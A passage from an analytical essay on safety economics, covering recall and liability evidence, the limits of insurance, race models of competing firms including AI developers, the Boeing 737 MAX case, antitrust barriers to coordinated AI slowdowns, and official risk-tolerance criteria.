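Aircraft manufacturers seem to suffer more than airlines after a crash. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that called the aircraft's structure into question, and that regulation and lawsuits did not fully explain the loss. A likely reason is that manufacturers sell to airlines, which employ engineers and buy many aircraft, rather than to passengers. But a fall in the share price need not make managers more careful. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline share prices after accidents and attributed them to short-term trading, which gives an airline no direct reason to be safer.

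The best-known evidence that markets punish unsafe products comes from recalls. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the rest of the market's movements. For 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981, they found that shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of the recall, about twelve times as much by one estimate. If that is right, a car maker has a strong reason to avoid defects even when nobody sues.

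Competing car makers' shares also fell, which weakens this argument because a careful firm gains less from its care if it also pays for its rivals' mistakes. The result itself may not hold. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reclassified some of the original data, kept only recalls with a clear stretch of days around them, and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses.

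Even if Jarrell and Peltzman were right, concern for reputation may not lead firms to make enough effort. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* fits a model to data on recalls and share prices. In the model, each recall reveals that the firm has made too little effort, and its prices recover only gradually. Reputation accounted for 8.3% of the firm's value, yet welfare was only 26% of the best achievable level. A tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy would close the gap in the model, but that would require a public authority.

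Recalls may do some good by themselves. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. The market is hard to credit for this, because a regulator oversees American car recalls and can order them.

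### The argument over product liability

Courts can act even when customers did not notice a danger beforehand. They can also influence precautions that no inspector could check, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver looks in the mirror. No rule could require the right number of glances, but a driver who must pay for every accident has a reason to choose it. Liability can give a factory manager a similar reason for care when deciding how hard to press a tired maintenance crew.

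Although Shavell's model makes liability look attractive, he later argued with A. Mitchell Polinsky that it is often not worth having for harm to customers. They argue that liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already provide. This added safety may be small, and it is expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive. *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010), a later reply to critics, compares this to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

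Their evidence comes from three industries in which liability grew sharply.

| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small private aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | More lawsuits over how well cars protect people in crashes | No detectable effect on deaths, 1950–1988 |
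| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | Vaccine stayed essentially the same |

The study of cars also examined five defects, including the Pinto's fuel tank. Liability was not necessary for any of the improvements that followed, though it may have made some of them happen sooner.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies tested only whether adding liability for defects made products safer. American courts had long held manufacturers liable for negligence when they added this liability in the 1960s and 1970s, and none of the studies covers a world in which an injured customer can't sue at all. This is a strong objection, and it greatly limits what we can conclude from the table about courts in general.

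Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that buyers learn of defects late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits can uncover facts that journalists and regulators then act on, so removing lawsuits might make both less effective. Overlap between courts and regulators is no more a reason to drop the courts than to drop the regulators. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often didn't make clear what they should change.

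In their rejoinder, Polinsky and Shavell say that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics had not cited a single study showing that liability reduced accident rates. Both points are fair, but the second has limited force because few studies exist and the effect is hard to measure. The exchange mostly shows that each side wants the other to carry the burden of proof.

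Regulators were at work throughout, which is the most important fact for the choice between courts and regulators. Polinsky and Shavell doubt the value of product liability chiefly where regulation is strong, and they call it "undoubtedly true" that liability would add more to safety without regulation. So their evidence can't show that courts would fail on their own. It also can't show that firms left to the market would be safe, since regulation is half of their explanation for why liability adds so little.

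### Late claims, unprovable claims and bankrupt defendants

The weaknesses of courts are easier to see when harm is slow or widespread. A company that discounts the future at 5% a year treats a $1 billion judgment thirty years away as a cost of about $230 million today, and the managers who made the decision will probably have retired by then. Even ordinary delay helps the defendant. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a man whose defective brakes cost him $100,000, and who settles for $60,000 rather than wait for a trial. They think this is realistic, and if it is typical, the manufacturer pays for only 60% of the harm.

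Requiring proof of causation can remove a firm's incentive to reduce risk altogether. Suppose 100 people in a town would get a certain cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions cause another 50 cases. For each of the 150 patients, the chance that the factory caused the illness is one in three. If the court requires proof that the factory more likely than not caused the illness, every claim will fail and the factory will pay nothing. If the factory had caused 150 extra cases, the chance would be 60% for each of the 250 patients. They could all win, and the factory would pay for 100 cancers it did not cause. Under this rule, the factory pays too little if it causes up to 100 cases and too much if it causes more.

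Some companies no longer have the money to pay claims by the time people make them. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with thousands of claims outstanding. A defendant that can't pay the damages it owes is called judgment-proof. Long delays make this problem worse because the company can pay out its profits to shareholders before the claims arrive.

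The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that a new product can be safer than the one it replaces yet carry an unfamiliar risk, and that courts find such products harder to judge. If courts are harsher on unfamiliar risks, liability can keep the safer product off the market, though a regulator could easily make the same mistake.

### Insurers

In theory, insurance is the best candidate to replace the regulator. Suppose the law required the owner of the plant, who has only $2 billion, to insure the full $20 billion of possible harm. If the insurer could see how much the owner spent on safety, competition would push the yearly premium towards the expected loss. The owner would then face the same total cost as society and would choose the 1 in 2,000 margin. The law would only have to set the amount of cover, and no official would have to decide how safe the plant should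 be.

Liability insurance has to be compulsory, because a firm with $2 billion has no reason to insure against losses that would fall on other people. The insurer also has to see what the firm is doing. If the premium is the same regardless, a fully insured owner saves nothing by being careful and will let the probability of an accident rise to 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 200 without insurance. Insurers limit this problem, which economists call moral hazard, by inspecting the plant and making the customer pay part of any loss. Both methods work well for boilers and warehouse fires, where an inspector knows what to look for.

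When accidents are rare, insurers have as little evidence about the risk as everyone else. After 100 accident-free plant-years, an insurer can rule out only accident rates above about 3 in 100 per year. At that rate, the fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $600 million a year, compared with $10 million for a plant with the safety margin that is best for society. An insurer that can't tell which premium is fair will probably charge a high price or refuse to sell, and it has no sound basis for giving a safer plant a discount.

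Losses that arrive together are also hard to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than $30 million. If a common fault triggers all the claims at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. Few insurers could survive that year, and those that could would charge heavily to hold so much capital in reserve.

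Nuclear power has all of these problems. In 1957, private insurers would offer about $60 million of cover for an American reactor, while an official study that year estimated $7 billion of property damage in its worst case. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government indemnity and capped total liability at $560 million. Today the operator of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Nobody is liable for damage above that, though Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

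The cap has the same effect on incentives as limited assets do. For comparison, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then close to $190 billion, including clean-up and dismantling the reactors. The shared fund is a clever way to raise money, but it gives an operator little reason to improve its own plant, because the operator owes the same $166 million for an accident at someone else's. It may give operators a reason to watch one another. A careless operator mainly stands to lose its own reactor, which is worth a great deal of money but much less than the harm a bad accident could do. American reactors need a federal licence as well as insurance, so insurance did not replace the regulator here.

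So far, insurers have mostly treated the AI risks they can measure differently from the rest. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to back policies from a start-up called Armilla that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer can test for such a failure, for instance a drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85%. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

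An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. The same newspaper had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Either amount would be useful in an ordinary lawsuit, but would do little for the victims of a catastrophe and give an insurer little reason to find out how likely one is. Exclusions leave the risk with the companies that use AI, which may make some of them more careful about what they buy but doesn't give anyone the money to cover the losses.

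### Where private discipline is enough

Polinsky and Shavell remark that a neighbourhood restaurant that keeps giving people food poisoning will soon lose its customers. The victims are the customers themselves, they fall ill within days, and most of them can guess why. Much the same is true of many hand tools and kitchen appliances, and a court that can award a few hundred thousand dollars can deal with most of the dangers that customers fail to notice. A regulator might still improve safety, but it would have to show that it was worth its cost.

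Private pressure only partly keeps cars safe. Customers pay for crash protection when they can see the test results, and accidents are common enough for defects to show up in the figures. But some of those test results come from the regulator, and pedestrians don't choose the cars that put them at risk. Airlines can judge an aircraft far better than their passengers can, so private pressure is probably stronger on aircraft manufacturers than on airlines.

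Customers, courts and insurers put too little pressure on firms that run chemical works or nuclear reactors, or that sell medicines whose side effects take twenty years to appear. Requiring more insurance or making claims easier to prove could increase that pressure, and would be worth doing. But courts cannot collect money that a firm doesn't have, and insurers cannot price a disaster accurately from a few hundred uneventful years. The pressure is enough for some AI products but not others. A company whose chatbot misquotes its refund policy will hear about it from customers within the week. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers, and the clean record before the attack would have been very little evidence of the risk.

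## How competition and financial pressure thin the margin

The owner of the $20 billion plant accepts a 1 in 200 chance of an accident each year because most of the harm would fall on other people. That incentive would be just as strong if the plant had no competitors and plenty of cash, and it gives the owner no reason to run a thinner margin next year than this year. Competition and a shortage of money do give the owner a reason, because they raise the firm's own cost for each unit of safety and can keep raising it.

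Suppose a unit of safety still costs the owner $10 million a year, but a rival has opened nearby. The maintenance shutdowns for each unit would send another $10 million of profit a year to the rival. The owner then minimises 20x + 20e^(−x), buys no safety, and lets the chance of an accident rise to 1 in 100. The best level of risk for society is still 1 in 2,000, because the rival gains what the owner loses. Even an owner who could pay for the entire $20 billion of harm would choose 1 in 1,000 because of the lost profit.

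A margin can also shrink in small steps. A firm that skips an inspection will almost certainly have no accident that year, so skipping it seems to save money without adding risk, and competitors have a reason to skip it too. A plant's neighbours would need centuries of records to notice the change in accident risk, so the firms see no reason in their own experience to stop.

### A race between two firms

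Two firms are racing to bring out a new product, and the winner gains 100. Each can be careful or hasty. If they take equal care, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster with probability 1% and a hasty winner with probability 5%. A disaster costs each firm 100, whichever firm caused it.

If both firms are careful, each expects to gain 50 from the race and lose 1 to the risk of disaster, a net 49. If a careful firm has a hasty rival, it wins 20% of the time. The chance of a disaster is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%, or 4.2%, so the careful firm expects 20 − 4.2 = 15.8.

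| Payoff to a firm that is | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 | 15.8 |
| Hasty | 75.8 | 45 |

Each firm does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and each gets 45 instead of 49. Each still has an even chance of winning, but a disaster is now five times as likely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table includes only the two firms' payoffs, so the incentive gap doesn't affect the result. A single company that owned both projects would be sure of the 100 and would have no reason to rush. Rushing does more harm when bystanders are also at risk. If the public also lost 10,000 in a disaster, both firms rushing would add 400 to the public's expected losses, while the two firms together would lose only 8.

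A fine of 30 for haste would make care the better choice in both columns, and neither firm would ever have to pay it. Both firms should therefore welcome a rule that binds them both, which is one reason why companies sometimes ask for regulation. (Another is that rules can keep out smaller rivals.)

In this example, the threat of a disaster makes a firm careful regardless of what its rival does only if the disaster would cost each firm more than 3,750. If it would cost less than about 940, each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Between those figures, each firm wants to be careful only if the other will be, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. At a cost of 1,000, a firm should be careful only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival will be too. At 2,000, that threshold falls to 29%.

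People who disagree about AI races often disagree about which of these ranges the world is in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that racing raises the risks so much that it isn't in the racer's own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, with players racing however large the catastrophe is. Both can be right given their own assumptions, because the size of a disaster restrains a firm only if the firm's restraint makes the disaster less likely. In the example above, a careful firm facing a hasty rival lowers the chance of disaster only from 5% to 4.2%. If the rival were certain to win, care would not lower the chance at all, and the size of the disaster would not affect the firm's decision.

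### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team is given a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

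The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. These balance when

safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

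or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. A team that then cut its safety by one percentage point would gain half a point from winning more often and lose half a point from the extra risk.

The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For μ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

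| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, which means that talent matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nobody's strength, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by skimping on safety, and a leader who can see a rival close behind also skimps. With low enmity, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than to know only their own, as in the second row.

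These percentages describe an invented race, so only their direction matters, and even that depends on the assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team gets zero after a disaster, so the model assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. That paper adds a windfall clause, a promise by firms to share very large profits, which leaves the losers better off. The winner would have to share a lot to change the two-firm race above. If it gave 45 of its 100 to the loser, care would become the best reply to a careful rival, but only by 49 to 48.8.

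The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide from moment to moment whether to keep advancing. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on the leading firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm continues if another month of development would raise its future profits by 5% and carries a 2% chance of ending them. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

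If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that this point comes no later than the one at which a firm would stop if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, it is also possible that neither firm ever stops, in which case disaster is certain. The same happens, no matter how good the monitoring is, if the firms have too little confidence that their rival is rational enough to stop.

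This complicates the earlier warning about information. In the earlier model, knowing how close a rival is can tempt a firm to hurry, but in the later one, knowing that the rival has stopped lets the firm stop too. Better monitoring does not always help in the later model, because with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Even in the best case, though, the two firms stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and a monopolist counts only its own profits. Perfect coordination between competitors would therefore remove the pressure to race but leave the incentive gap unchanged.

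### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. The following July American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing kept part of the business by offering a re-engined 737 that it had not yet decided to build. Its board approved the aircraft, the 737 MAX, a month later.

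The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter that, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training first. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines, its first customer, $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training, and Southwest's first order was for 150. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to describe MCAS. They worried that presenting it as a new function would mean more certification work and more training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

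Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing. The first version could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and needed two different kinds of measurement to activate. Boeing extended the system to low speeds, let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time and dropped one of the measurements. MCAS then relied on a single sensor for the angle of the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing considered this safe enough because it assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

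Boeing employees acting for the FAA did most of the certification work. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed knew only about the weaker version of MCAS. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to remind their pilots how to stop the tail from moving by itself. That December its engineers estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life of 30 to 45 years, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the MCAS software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same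 way, killing 157 people.

Authorities around the world grounded the MAX, and the United States kept it grounded for twenty months. When the FAA let it fly again, the agency required MCAS to compare both sensors and every MAX pilot to train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and forbids them to pressure employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf.

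Boeing still does much of its own certification, and since September 2025 the FAA has been gradually restoring Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. Congress and the FAA tried to fix delegation rather than end it, probably because the agency has far too few engineers to do the work itself.

Boeing's case shows how competition can reduce a safety margin without anyone deciding that a smaller one is acceptable. Rivalry with Airbus led Boeing to re-engine the 737. The sales promise then made simulator training expensive for the company, which gave its staff a reason to describe a powerful system as a minor one. Each step influenced how people estimated the risk, so the margin could shrink without a change to the official limit.

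The 737 MAX is a poor example of the incentive gap, however. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, over a hundred times what it would have owed Southwest on those first 150 aircraft. A company that had correctly estimated the risk would have made MCAS check both sensors out of self-interest alone. Boeing seems to have underestimated the danger while under pressure to find it small, so making it liable for still more of the harm might not have helped.

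We also can't infer from a single case how often competitive pressure compromises safety. People study the MAX because it crashed, while hurried designs that turn out well rarely get long reports. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable failure. After the first MAX crash, the FAA had its own estimate of the risk and chose to wait, so the second crash is evidence against the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

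### Profits, debt and accidents

Economists have tested whether financial pressure usually makes firms less safe by comparing many firms over many years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). She used each airline's margin from the previous year so that losses resulting from an accident would not be mistaken for its cause. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and whatever affected all airlines in a given year.

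An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it hard to attribute both profits and safety to good managers, unless the managers changed along with the profits.

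Small airlines accounted for most of the effect. Among the largest airlines there was no clear link between profits and accidents, and in separate data from 1981 to 1986, the more profitable large airlines reported slightly more of the less serious incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. She also found no increase in accident risk after the government deregulated the industry in 1978, which counts against the view that competition by itself makes flying dangerous.

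A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 suggests that the poorest firms aren't always the most dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, and least safe when they were close to their profit target. That makes sense if managers are most tempted to economise when a small saving would let them reach the target.

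Accidents at work are far more common than air crashes, so they allow a stronger test. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. These figures come from comparing each workplace with itself over time. Debt in the two previous years predicted injuries, but later debt did not, so injuries are unlikely to have driven companies into debt.

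Cohn and Wardlaw concede that this correlation is not strong evidence of cause, and for that reason they look at three events that changed how much cash some companies had:

- A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- The credit crisis that began in 2007 hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had to spend on their other businesses.

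Each estimate compares workplaces affected by an event with similar ones that were not. Together, the estimates imply that one standard deviation more cash flow reduces injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, but estimates from three unrelated events are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries also rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders press it to cut costs.

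However, a 2014 study by the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse at American nuclear reactors after price-regulated utilities sold them to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. On some measures, it improved. Utilities had sold about half of the country's reactors in this way, and critics had feared that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that weren't sold, using unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation.

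Mining shows a third pattern, in which injuries and breaches of safety rules rise substantially when business suddenly improves. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, by Charles, Johnson and colleagues, found this in American mines by using movements in world metal prices. If a shortage of cash were the main problem, high prices should have made the mines safer.

These findings are compatible because what a firm gives up for safety depends on its circumstances. A small airline or an indebted manufacturer gives up cash, which is scarce, so more money means fewer accidents. A mine in a boom gives up production, because repairs interrupt mining when ore is worth most. For a reactor selling at market prices, safety and output often go together. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day if electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, and an unplanned shutdown stops that income. Under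 price regulation, customers had often borne part of the loss, so selling at market prices gave owners a stronger reason to prevent faults that shut a reactor down.

That reason is weaker for faults that do not interrupt production until they cause a catastrophe. The studies provide little evidence about those, because there were too few to count. Federal inspectors also monitored the reactors, airlines and mines throughout, so Hausman's result doesn't show that profit would keep an unregulated reactor safe.

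The mining study is probably the closest parallel to an AI race. The leading AI developers can raise enormous sums, so they are unlikely to skip a safety test because they can't afford the staff. They are short of time, because a rival may release first while they are still testing. If that is right, making these companies richer would not widen their safety margins, and could narrow them if it raised the value of being ahead.

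### Why firms can't simply agree to slow down

If both firms in a race would be better off being careful, the obvious remedy is an agreement to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if everyone else joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the example, a firm that breaks a promise to be careful gets 75.8 while its honest rival gets 15.8, so a promise does little unless breaches can be detected and punished. Some AI companies' safety policies allow them to relax safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them.

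Competition law is a further obstacle. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), describes their claim that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

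The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but that choice hurts a firm most in the race, where it goes from 45 to 15.8 if its rival carries on. Their complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees meant this as a reason for governments to act, but the plaintiffs offer it as a sign that the coordination had already begun.

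A court would have good reason to be wary of competitors who agree to hold back a product, because they can usually raise their profits by doing so, whether or not the agreement makes anyone safer, and they nearly always have a respectable explanation. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous.

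Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration responded coldly. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions and new regulations at the same time, though he said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

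For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of outside competition specialists whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most of them, too, opposed a formal exemption, but they thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Several panellists thought courts could already tell narrow safety work from a plot to restrict competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the authorities are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that panellist is right, a letter might give companies little comfort, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

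Much safety work doesn't require companies to slow down, and the law leaves more room for it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several ways to work together, with varying degrees of protection, but uncertainty can still deter them. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only those of each other's models that were already on the market, and says that fear of competition law may discourage joint tests of unreleased ones. Such tests could find a danger before it reached the public. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise warns that the risk of an investigation may deter clearly beneficial cooperation.

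A waiver would make it legal for companies to talk, but they would still need a way to detect and punish cheating. They would also choose the margin that suited them jointly. The two firms in the race would count a loss of 200 from a disaster and ignore the public's loss of 10,000. One member of the Chamber's panel who opposed any exemption concluded that the government should regulate frontier AI before release, because the developers had shown that their incentives would not keep it safe. A public rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of rushing without requiring competitors to make a deal, but a national rule would not bind rivals abroad.

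## How public authorities decide how much risk is tolerable

An authority that writes a rule for every firm in an industry has to set a limit on risk. Many official limits are based on something simple, such as the death rate in dangerous trades or a guess at how many ways an aircraft's systems could fail disastrously.

### What people do and what they say

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from people's behaviour how much risk they tolerate. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit for long-established activities. For each activity he estimated deaths per hour of exposure and valued the benefit by what people spent on the activity or earned from it. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from things they chose to do, such as skiing or flying a private plane, as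 from things imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

This method treats any existing risk as one that people accept. If the neighbours of the $20 billion plant have lived for years with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, they count as tolerating it, even though they couldn't have known the figure and could have refused the risk only by moving. The method is therefore a poor guide for regulating firms, because the firms chose many of the existing risks themselves. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results also depended heavily on how the data were handled.

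In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies and judge how safe each ought to be. The respondents thought most of the thirty were too dangerous, whereas Starr's assumption implied that they would mostly be content with current levels of risk. They accepted more risk from voluntary activities, but they made similar allowances for risks that were familiar, well understood or under the control of the person taking them.

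A follow-up study in 1979 showed how much dread matters. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty, while experts ranked it twentieth. The members ranked it first even though they thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, because they worried about what a very bad year would be like.

Surveys have a weakness too, because respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up for it. A few dozen people in an Oregon university town are also a weak basis for national policy. But these studies make it hard to believe that a single exchange rate between risk and benefit, inferred from accident statistics, captures what the public wants.

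### Britain's three bands

The British limits rely more on behaviour than on surveys. Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, set out the three bands that HSE uses for the yearly risk of death to an individual:

| Band | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
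| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE chose 1 in 1,000 as the ceiling for workers because it was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers faced, apart from fishermen and a few small groups such as divers. It set the public's ceiling ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, because the public has the risk imposed on it. Starr's factor would have made it a thousand times lower. The public's ceiling is close to the risk of dying on the roads, since 5,000 deaths a year in a population of 57 million is about 1 in 11,000. One in a million is tiny compared with the ordinary chance of dying in a given year.

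German railway engineers start with the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, whose yearly risk of death from natural causes they put at 2 in 10,000. They assume that everyone is exposed to twenty technical systems at once and allow each system 5% of that risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The French rule for railways is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one.

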